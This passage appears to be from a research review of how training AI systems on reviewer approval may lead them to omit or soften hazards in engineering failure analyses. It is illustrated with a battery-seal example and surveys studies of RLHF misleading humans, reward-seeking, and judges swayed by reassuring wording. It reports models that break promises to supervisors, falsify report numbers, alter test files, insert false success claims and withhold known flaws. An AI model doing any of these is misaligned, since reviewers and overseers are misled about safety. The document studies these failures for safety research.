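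The drawing shows the same fitting whether the seal is slim or durable. The reviewer notices the better cooling but does not connect it with the seal. If the failure analysis lists no leak, the reviewer assigns probability s to a slim seal and subtracts 5s from the pack's value. The system can also pay for an aging test of the durable seal, which settles which seal the pack has but costs 0.5 and does not improve the pack.

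| Choice | True value | Looks worth, s = 20% | Looks worth, s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable seal, clean report | 8 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Durable seal, clean report, aging test | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Slim seal, clean report | 4 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Slim seal, leak reported | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At 20% suspicion, the slim seal with a clean report looks best, although it is worth half as much as the durable seal. This is deceptive inflation, because the reviewer overestimates the slim seal by 4 and would not have overestimated the durable seal. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the reviewer would have underestimated the durable seal by 1. At 50% suspicion, the aging test looks best, and the system gives up 0.5 of real value to remove an underestimate of 2.5.

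The switch comes at 30%. Without the test, no amount of suspicion would help, because suspicion discounts both clean reports equally and the slim seal keeps its cooling advantage. A more skeptical reviewer therefore makes the pack safer only if a safe design can be shown to be safe. The candid report on the slim seal does not look best at any level of suspicion.

Lang and colleagues leave out systems that communicate outcomes directly to the reviewer. The example extends their model by treating the written report as part of the result, much as they treat the log.

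Developers who knew exactly what the reviewer believed could try to correct for it, and sometimes this would recover the reviewer's true values. In other cases, different sets of values would lead the reviewer to make the same choices, so developers could not tell them apart however much feedback they collected. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small cases with a simulated reviewer. It produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

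### Hidden hazards and unseen ones

The slim seal with a clean report earns the same score whether the system knows that the seal hardens and omits this fact, or does not know and reports sincerely. The reviewer overestimates the pack by 4 in both cases.

Lang and colleagues assume that the trained policy has full information, so their examples never involve a policy that lacks it. Their proof, however, compares only true and apparent values, so it also covers a policy with no more information than the reviewer. Even if the system has no information about seals, training can favor the slim seal, because packs with that seal cool better and reviewers have no reason to mark them down.

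Even when hazards bring no advantage in performance, review changes which hazards remain. Suppose that out of 100 packs, 20 have a hazard that reviewers can see, 20 have one that they can't, and 60 have none. Reviewers reject 18 of the packs with a visible hazard and accept everything else. The accepted packs are safer overall, since 22 of 82 have a hazard, compared with 40 of 100 before review. But 20 of those 22 hazards are ones reviewers can't see, up from half before review. If developers train the system on these verdicts, it learns to avoid visible hazards and gets no signal about the others.

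The reviewer can't always fix this by choosing more carefully. Lang and colleagues construct a case with three outcomes, two of which look alike to the reviewer. In battery terms, those two are a slim seal and a durable seal, and the third is a visible assembly fault that choosing the durable seal occasionally causes. Training doesn't lead to the durable seal whichever way the reviewer leans, because preferring packs without the fault favors the slim seal, which never causes one, and preferring the fault favors the fault itself.

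If the system does not know that the seal hardens, it will leave the row about the leak empty even when it is rewarded for reporting everything it knows. Comparing versions of the system from before and after training would not reveal the hazard either. Somebody has to learn about the hazard first, from an aging test, field data or an engineer who has seen such seals fail.

### What an honest answer is

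Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty in a way that allows for this kind of ignorance. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if no other answer ŷ is more probable according to the system's own model of the world, A, given what it has observed:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat y$$

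An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, so an honest answer can still be untruthful. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a soccer referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and when they are wrong, the referee who repeats their call is honest but mistaken. Another referee, who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, ignores a correct call and makes an honest mistake too. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but misread it. A design system could miss the aging seal for either reason.

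Defining honesty as giving one's best guess works poorly in failure analysis when a hazard is unlikely but serious. A system that gives the seal a 5% chance of leaking would honestly answer "it will not leak", yet a 5% chance of a fire belongs near the top of the list of hazards. Reviewers need to ask how likely the leak is, or whether it can happen at all. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that asking for probabilities would need a different definition of honesty.

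### Why correct feedback may not be enough

Friedl and colleagues use this definition to study eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly even about things its developers cannot observe. In their model, an evaluator forms a best guess about the right answer and rewards the system for matching it.

If the evaluator is always right during training, at least two rules earn full reward. The system can say what it believes, or it can say what the evaluator would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call a system that follows the second rule an evaluation simulator. For the battery pack, training might use loose bolts and undersized pumps, which experts always judge correctly, so both rules would give the same answers. The rules give different answers when someone asks about a seal in its ninth year and the experts' guess is wrong.

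Under the impossibility theorem, a training method may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and if the method does not favor any one of the systems that answer optimally in training.

The word "may" is necessary because the theorem gives no probability. Real training methods can favor some solutions over others, and the theorem does not establish whether they favor honesty. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the model, such as the linear probes that Bottman and Oblomkov used, which might distinguish two systems that behave identically in training.

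A companion theorem has a stronger conclusion. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that answers optimally is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can observe, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

The kind of error the reviewer makes affects whether honesty is the system's best strategy. Suppose the system believes that the seal is 70% likely to leak, and the reviewer gets one question in five wrong at random. The answer "leaks" matches the reviewer's view with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and "holds" matches it with probability 0.38. Honesty is the best strategy here, as it would be at any random error rate below one half.

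If the reviewer instead never reports a leak that isn't there but misses 80% of real ones, "leaks" matches the reviewer's verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and "holds" matches it with probability 0.86. The system now earns more by saying the opposite of what it believes. In this example, honesty still earns more as long as the reviewer misses fewer than about 29% of real leaks.

The companion theorem requires that the best answers depend on the state of the world and that an answer affect nothing except its own reward. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about "the seal" means the same thing to both.

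In another way, their setting favors honesty more than ordinary design review does. Their evaluator rewards agreement on the facts, so reporting a leak that the evaluator also believes in earns full reward. A reviewer who accepts or rejects packs may reward the same report less because they believe the leak is real.

### How readers interpret silence

Lang and colleagues assume a reviewer who forms beliefs without knowing the system's policy. They also consider a reviewer who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly from it, for whom J_obs equals J. If the system always chose slim seals and said nothing, this second reviewer would value every clean report at 4. Lang and colleagues call such a reviewer unrealistic, but economists have studied how much a reader can infer by working out who would want to stay silent.

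Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under some conditions no seller benefits from staying silent about quality. Suppose sellers offer seals that last 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 years, with each lifespan equally common. Each seller knows how long their own seal lasts and can either publish that figure at no cost or withhold it, but cannot falsify it. Buyers pay according to how long they expect a seal to last.

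If no seller published a figure, buyers would expect the average of 6 years, so the sellers of 8- and 10-year seals would do better to publish. The seals without a figure would then average 4 years, so the seller of 6-year seals would also do better to publish. That would lower the average to 3 years, so the seller of 4-year seals would publish too, and buyers could infer that any seal without a figure lasts 2 years. Economists call this unraveling, and it depends on buyers knowing that every seller has the information.

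Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would change the company's share price but not its earnings. In one, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

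The seals show how this works. If half of all sellers have never tested their seals, the untested ones average 6 years. Suppose informed sellers of 2- and 4-year seals keep quiet and the others publish. Out of 100 sellers, 50 are silent because they don't know, and 10 of each short-lived kind are silent because they do. Silent seals then last on average

$$\frac{50 \times 6 + 10 \times 2 + 10 \times 4}{70} \approx 5.1 \text{ years}$$

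That is between 4 and 6, so no informed seller gains by switching. Sellers with bad news do better by passing as ignorant, and sellers who are ignorant get a little less than their seals are worth. If only a tenth of sellers were ignorant, buyers would expect about 3.4 years from a silent seller, and only informed sellers with 2-year seals would still hide them.

A design system resembles Dye's manager more than Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers. Language models miss hazards through lack of skill, so a reviewer who finds no row about the seal can't tell whether the system had detected a hazard there. As systems improve, a missing row should become stronger evidence of bad news, at least to a reviewer who keeps track of what the systems can detect.

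But readers may not draw such inferences even when they should. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game as either senders, who had private information, or receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were correct on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what a lack of disclosure means.

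This was a simple laboratory game, and engineers who review battery packs may be warier than its receivers. Lack of feedback is still a concern, because if a seal fails after eight years, the news comes much too late to correct the reviewer who passed it and may never reach that person. The senders needed accurate beliefs about receivers to profit from their trust, but a trained system needs no such beliefs because its reward already reflects how reviewers respond to a missing row.

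### Which assumptions carry over

No trained design system satisfies all the conditions of these models.

| Assumption | Where it matters | A trained design system |
|---|---|---|
| The same design and report always show the reviewer the same things | Theorem of Lang and colleagues | Meets it if its files reach the reviewer unchanged |
| The reviewer's beliefs do not adjust to the system's actual policy | Theorem of Lang and colleagues | Meets it if the reviewer stays fixed during training; people may learn |
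| Training finds the policy that looks best | Theorem of Lang and colleagues | Meets it only roughly |
| Reward depends on matching the evaluator's best guess | Both theorems of Friedl and colleagues | Meets it only if someone scores the analysis for accuracy |
| An answer affects nothing except its own reward | Friedl and colleagues on learnable mistakes | Meets it for a report on a finished design, but not if the report leads to changes |
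| The sender can keep quiet but cannot misstate | Grossman, Milgrom and Dye | Does not meet it |
| The reader knows that the sender is informed | Grossman and Milgrom | Does not meet it |

The theorem of Lang and colleagues can still apply when training is imperfect. Their proof works for any two policies where one looks better but is worth less, whether or not either is optimal. This includes the case of a half-trained system that has drifted toward slim seals.

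A more serious gap is that the disclosure models rule out false statements. In these models, a seller can withhold a test result showing that a seal lasts 2 years but can't claim that it lasts 10. A design system can lower a severity rating, and a reviewer may be unable to prove the rating wrong. Unraveling fails even if the reviewer treats every missing row as bad news, because the system can fill the row with a reassuring number.

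## Training experiments on misleading reviewers

An AI earns extra reward for a reassuring severity rating only if reviewers believe it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong work more believable to real people. Lang and colleagues analyzed the same method theoretically.

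### Human reviewers against the clock

The team chose two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model picked between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

Paying people to score every training attempt would have cost too much, so the team used rewards that approximated human judgment. For the stories, the reward came from another model that predicted human verdicts. The team tried a task-specific version, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general version, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, a pilot study showed that people relied mainly on two or three simple tests of their own, so a program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem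 and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

After the models were trained, 35 freelancers judged the arguments, with access to the story and three minutes for each argument. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Reviewers did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

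| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Models trained on true correctness instead improved at the task, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

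The trained model's programs were also harder to check. The incorrect ones had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can inspect separately) and more tangled logic, so reviewers resorted to running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the reviewer wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model made fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

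A battery pack could similarly have its fault somewhere reviewers rarely look, while every part they usually check is sound. The programs came without any account of their weaknesses, though, so they are evidence about designs more than about failure analyses. The arguments about stories are closer to failure analyses because they were written to justify an answer, and in some of them the trained model invented statistics or quoted selectively. But nobody asked either model to list what might be wrong with its work.

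### A replication that came out differently

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found serious problems with the story task. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the model being trained received only about the first 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could favor plausible arguments but had no way to identify the correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

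They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Shortening the stories therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but probably not all of the original result.

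This replication covers one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part. They showed that a better-informed model learns to be right more often, but they did not measure whether its remaining errors had become more convincing. In the programming task, they also found shortened inputs in roughly a third of the problems and a limit on program length that could have encouraged dense code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the programming effect, so the programming result is the more reliable half of the study.

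*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* is a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. There, the original team replies that shortening is common in training software and that it hid the story from the reward model to imitate reviewers who have no time to read it. The original paper mentions neither choice and calls its training standard, so the critics' argument is stronger. The story result does not show what happens when a reviewer can check the answer.

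However, reviewers normally cannot check the answer when a seal hardens over eight years. On that reading, the story experiment supports the models of Lang and colleagues, because training on approval made the work look better without improving it. The experiment is poor evidence of concealment, because the model usually lacked the information it would have had to conceal. The nearest equivalent is a design system that doesn't know whether the seal lasts and learns to write confidently that it does.

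### Vaguer text and automated reviewers

Other experiments have since found similar effects without relying on Wen and colleagues' code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). After training, more than 80% of replies received the top rating from an evaluator, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds became more common on the study's Marketplace benchmark. This is the closest result to the battery row worded "monitor as appropriate". But the study tested general assistant replies, and nobody has checked whether the same training makes hazard lists vaguer.

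*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) replaced human reviewers with automated ones and trained a model to satisfy three language-model judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its true accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The model had found ways of being wrong that judges in general accept, so adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. Making the judge commit to its own answer before ruling on the model's did help. In a check of 128 items, it then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. In design review, the reviewer would have to list the pack's hazards before reading the system's list, which is harder than solving a question with one right answer.

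*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no clear evidence that preference training increases one kind of dishonesty: pretending to comply with a harmful request while giving a useless answer. Across six public checkpoints (saved versions of models), those trained on preferences did this slightly less often than those trained only on example answers, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44). A comparison of six checkpoints could easily miss a moderate effect. Faking help with a harmful request is also very different from leaving a leak out of a failure analysis, since the person asking is hardly a reviewer whose approval the training represents.

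The form of the text accompanying an answer affects how often reviewers are misled, even without further training. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) had people judge a model's answers with different kinds of explanation attached, and measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it set out the answer's merits and demerits together. This is a modest argument for attaching a failure analysis to a design. It assumes that the listed demerits are real, and training on approval can make that less likely.

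### Two copies with opposite beliefs

None of these experiments shows why a trained model writes what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tried to find out by changing what a model believes about its grader. "Belief" here means information that the model acts on as if it were true. They worked in four steps.

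1. They describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. A language model expands the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents set out what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it, so there is no behavior to copy.
3. One copy of the model under study trains on these documents, and another copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
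4. Both copies do the same task, and the team compares how often each shows the behavior.

Let R be the rate of a behavior f, G the grader and D the developer, with subscripts for what each prefers. The measured gap is

$$R(G_f,\, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f},\, D_f)$$

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the developer. Their preferences must conflict because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might only have been trying to please its user. Højmark and colleagues trained the belief into the model because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

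They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The main subject was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The team used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. On average over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise in following the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

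The team then tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its programming work, but it can get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model promised and then used the tool. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
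|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so telling it that completion was rewarded changed little. The documents saying that honesty was rewarded nearly ended the behavior, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents mention honesty so often.

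A further task is the closest of these experiments to a falsified test record. The model has to file a regulatory report and faces bad consequences unless it falsifies the numbers. The same pattern appeared: beliefs about the grader made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint. (Another task in the study is closer still in subject. The model writes a program to file an airworthiness report, and every sensor reading is over the legal limit. But there the team scored only the style of the code.)

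Falsifying a number is more blatant than leaving a leak off a list, because the system can always claim to have overlooked the leak. A system willing to falsify numbers for reward might well omit hazards too, but the experiment didn't test that. The model was also reporting readings it had been given, whereas writing a failure analysis requires finding the hazard.

These results come from a single training run of one family of models. The documents also described situations much like the promise task, so the results show that a belief about the grader can affect how honest a model is, but they are weaker evidence of how often models form such beliefs on their own. The method also trains the model it measures. Any accidental slant in the documents should affect both checkpoints, so the growth in the gap from one checkpoint to the other is more trustworthy than the gap at either one.

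Learning to cheat in one narrow way may make a model more responsive to what graders reward in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on programming tasks until they passed by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same documents about coding style, which never mention altering test files. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2. If this carried over to engineering, a design system that had learned to exploit errors in its simulator might also become more responsive to what reviewers of its failure analyses reward.

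### Trained habit or belief about the reviewer

A habit of passing simple tests could be enough to explain the programs in the 2024 study. Training rewarded passing simple tests, and the human reviewers also wrote simple tests, so the habit would have worked on both. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what reviewers would test, but their experiment can't distinguish that from the habit. Højmark and colleagues don't count high reward alone as reward-seeking. They exclude a well-known boat-racing program, which learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race but showed no sign of having any notion of a score-keeper.

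The late o3 checkpoint is different, since its behavior depended on what it had read about the grader. No change in reward was necessary. The two explanations lead to different predictions for the missing leak row:

| What changes | If the omission is a habit | If the system is reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| The system learns that a new reviewer pays for confirmed hazards | Row stays missing until further training restores it | Row returns at once |
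| A new reviewer takes over and the system does not find out | Row stays missing | Row stays missing |
| An auditor plants a leak, and the system recognizes the test | Row stays missing, and the auditor notices | Row appears, and the system passes |
| The system concludes that nobody will score the analysis | Row stays missing | Hard to predict, with no reviewer's preference to follow |

The audit row is the most awkward for developers. A planted leak, a known flaw put in the design to test whether the analysis reports it, would reliably expose a habit of omitting hazards. But a reward-seeking system could report every planted leak and still omit real ones in ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues make the same argument about safety evaluations in general, and add that further training may only teach such a model where honesty is rewarded. In practice a system could have both problems, with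 some omissions ingrained and others open to change.

Their method could be adapted to the battery pack. One copy of the design system would be trained on documents in which reviewers reward clean reports while the chief engineer wants every leak listed, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both would then analyze a pack with a planted leak. If the leak appeared in 10% of one copy's analyses and 90% of the other's, beliefs about the reviewer would be influencing the report. If it appeared in 10% of both, the more likely explanations would be habit, ignorance, or that the copies hadn't absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues say they can't rule out this last explanation when a new model shows no gap. Asking each copy what reviewers reward would help check for it, though some of their models recalled the documents when questioned but failed to use them in complex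 tasks.

### Flaws that models know and do not state

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model can put into words the flaws it can detect. They trained models on human examples to summarize texts, identify whether a summary had flaws, and critique it. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them.

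The study then compared three abilities. G, for generator, is the average quality of the model's answers. D, for discriminator, is the quality achieved when the model produces two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed. C, for critique, is the quality achieved when it writes a critique of both answers and a person's rating of how serious the critiques are decides which to keep. The gap of interest is

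$$\text{critique gap} = D - C$$

Suppose the system draws two layouts for the battery. If it can pick the safer layout through its own yes-or-no verdicts more reliably than an engineer can by reading its written criticisms, then those criticisms omit some of what it detects.

Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and a logic puzzle, and a negative one for addition and a reading test. The gap for summaries stayed roughly constant as models grew. They concluded that larger models still had relevant knowledge they did not express as critiques. Some of that knowledge may be of little use to an engineer. For instance, a model might rate a summary as flawed because it recognizes a careless author's writing style, without having noticed any particular error.

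These models had never been trained to win a reviewer's approval, so training had not rewarded them for withholding information. A design system could therefore leave out hazards it can detect even before training rewards it for doing so. The models are also four years old, so their exact gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured the gap between what models know and what they say, using models trained on factual questions with rewards from a language-model judge. At the judges' default threshold, the models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judges had accepted them. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the models then withheld answers they knew on 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions. They also declined more often on the kinds of question where their judge was least likely to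 accept answers.

This is the most direct evidence that a reviewer's pattern of rejections can train a model to withhold information it could give. If a reviewer often dismisses true warnings about seals, the design system could learn to leave seals out of its analyses in general, even for packs it was not trained on. This omission would be harder to notice than a model declining to answer a factual question, because a failure analysis with no leak row still looks complete.

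A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals what its report leaves out. In one run of the promise task, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the late o3 checkpoint wrote that it was about to deceive its supervisor, then broke the promise without telling the user. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide. On tasks built to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted on its preferences in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came with no written reasoning about it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

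Reading a model's internal activity also has limits. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe still found the right verdict inside models that had stopped giving it, but a different probe that Wen and colleagues tried on their programming model did little better than chance. That probe had detected deliberately planted bad behavior almost perfectly in another model. It may have measured the wrong signal, or the programming model may not have represented internally that its programs were wrong, which would have left nothing for a probe to find.

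## Whether automated reviewers mark down disclosed weaknesses

A design system gains from hiding a leak only if disclosing it would lower the reviewer's score for the pack. Researchers can test this directly with an automated reviewer. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model keeps no memory between sessions, so it can review the same document repeatedly with one detail changed. No published audit appears to have done this with engineering failure analyses. Most of the evidence comes from scientific papers, whose authors also describe their work's weaknesses when they submit it.

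*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers don't discuss limitations at all, and names fear of rejection as one cause. Automated reviewers could add to that fear. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Ye and colleagues that language models are 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations the authors disclosed. But a reviewer can repeat a limitation without lowering the paper's score for it.

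### Negative words and low scores

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference in which a language model reviewed 100 papers by people and a matching set written by models. To identify papers on topics such as bias, risks, attacks and limitations, they counted negative keywords in the abstracts. Human papers with more of these keywords tended to get lower scores. Model-written papers kept a positive tone however many of the keywords they contained, and those with more tended to get higher scores. The team concluded that the reviewer undervalues critical topics when the framing is negative and overvalues them when it is positive.

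If that is right, a design system could keep the leak row and write that "the sealed fitting provides robust protection against coolant leakage". Anyone checking for missing rows would find the leak listed. Rewording might even raise its score more than omission would, since the model-written papers gained from mentioning such topics.

The study has firmer evidence that wording matters. Li, Gu and colleagues had a model polish the phrasing of human papers without changing the content. When it polished 40% of the text, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the 6 needed for acceptance.

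The keyword result, however, doesn't show that automated reviewers penalize candor. A paper about attacks on AI systems can mention attacks and risks throughout without admitting any weakness of its own. Papers on such topics may also differ in quality or style from the rest. The model-written papers reported results that the model had predicted without running the experiments, so it could easily predict favorable ones. The study also states that the human abstracts became more positive in tone as the negative keywords increased, which would count against its explanation, though this may be a wording error.

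### Taking the limitations out

A cleaner test changes only the disclosure. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) deleted the statements of limitations from 21 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and compared the effect with that of deleting matched background text. AI reviewers estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Deleting the limitations changed that estimate by −1.1 points with a GPT model as reviewer and by −1.4 with Claude Opus 5.5, so hiding them brought no measurable gain.

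This is the most direct evidence available, and it goes against a general penalty for candor. But 21 papers is a small sample, and the limitations that authors admit to are often mild or softened by the text around them. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of limitations sections in language research, describes a "soft landing", in which authors follow a limitation with future work or a reason why it was unavoidable. It also found that when other text came just before a limitation, that text reported strong results 17.5% of the time. Deleting a softened admission removes little bad news, so the finding may not carry over to a serious hazard, such as a fitting that can leak onto live electronics.

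Another of Guo's experiments shows how much the faults listed in a review can affect a paper's rating. Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 each reviewed the same 79 papers. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the reviews and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate each paper from the remaining criticism alone. Its ratings favored acceptance for 35% to 38% of the papers when it used Opus 4.6's criticism and for 1% when it used Opus 5.5's.

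The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the older one. In a check of 30 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol found support in the paper for 83% of the newer version's listed weaknesses and 87% of the older one's, so the two were about equally accurate. When Guo had all the criticism rewritten in neutral language that kept every technical point, the gap in acceptance shrank from 35 points to 24. So about a third of the gap came from wording, and the rest from the number or seriousness of the faults.

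Critics wrote these lists, and a reviewer may respond differently to faults that authors disclose themselves. But a failure analysis is also a list of faults, and a reviewer who reads it more closely than the drawing is in a similar position to GPT-6.1 Sol. Seeing the work itself reduces the effect somewhat. On 22 papers that the two Opus versions rated from the criticism, the newer lists lowered acceptance by 47 points when the raters saw only the criticism and by 36 points when they also saw the paper.

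The penalty may also depend on how damaging the disclosure sounds. ICLR now requires authors to state how they used AI, and Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, replaced only that statement in 150 submissions. Six automated reviewers each gave two ratings to every version they received. Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered the ratings significantly for three reviewers, and a statement that AI had done all the work lowered the average rating for all six. Using AI is not a flaw in the way that a leak is, but the pattern suggests that automated reviewers might mark a failure analysis down heavily for a row about a fire and not at all for one about a faded label.

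Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, and added the statement about the AI agent to accepted papers one at a time. Where the penalty was statistically significant, adding the statement led to the rejection of 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers than reviewing the unchanged paper a second time did. With one reviewer that could also give fractional ratings, the difference was 77 points. Many papers tie on a six-level scale, so a small penalty often doesn't change a paper's rank, but on a fine scale almost any penalty drops it below a competitor. Reinforcement learning on a fractional score would be sensitive to small penalties in the same way.

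### Assurances of success

Reviewers may also reward reassurance. The clearest case in training is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that simulates software environments by predicting what a computer would return after an AI agent's action, such as a typed command. A language-model judge scored these predictions on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. During reinforcement learning, the model began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

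The battery equivalent would be "all fittings verified leak-free" in an analysis that nobody had verified. The developers don't report how much the phrases added to the score, so the case shows that this can happen but not how strong the effect is. They describe three countermeasures. A program checked some predictions against known answers, and its score had a tenth of the weight in the combined reward. The judge marked predictable content by exact match, so praise there earned nothing. The judge also saw only the prediction, never the model's reasoning. The first two need a known right answer, and there is none for a seal that may fail in its ninth year.

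Automated judges can reward a persuasive tone even when nobody has trained a model to exploit them. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judges on incorrect math solutions from six benchmarks, with persuasive language added. The added language often inflated the scores, and all 14 judges were susceptible.

Cautious language can lower an automated reviewer's score. In examples from *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a study of automated hiring, two Llama models gave scores of 1 or 2 to sensible interview answers that began with "I try to". These are selected examples from older models. But an honest failure analysis needs phrases like "may leak" and "probably within ten years", and a reviewer that scored this way would mark it down for them.

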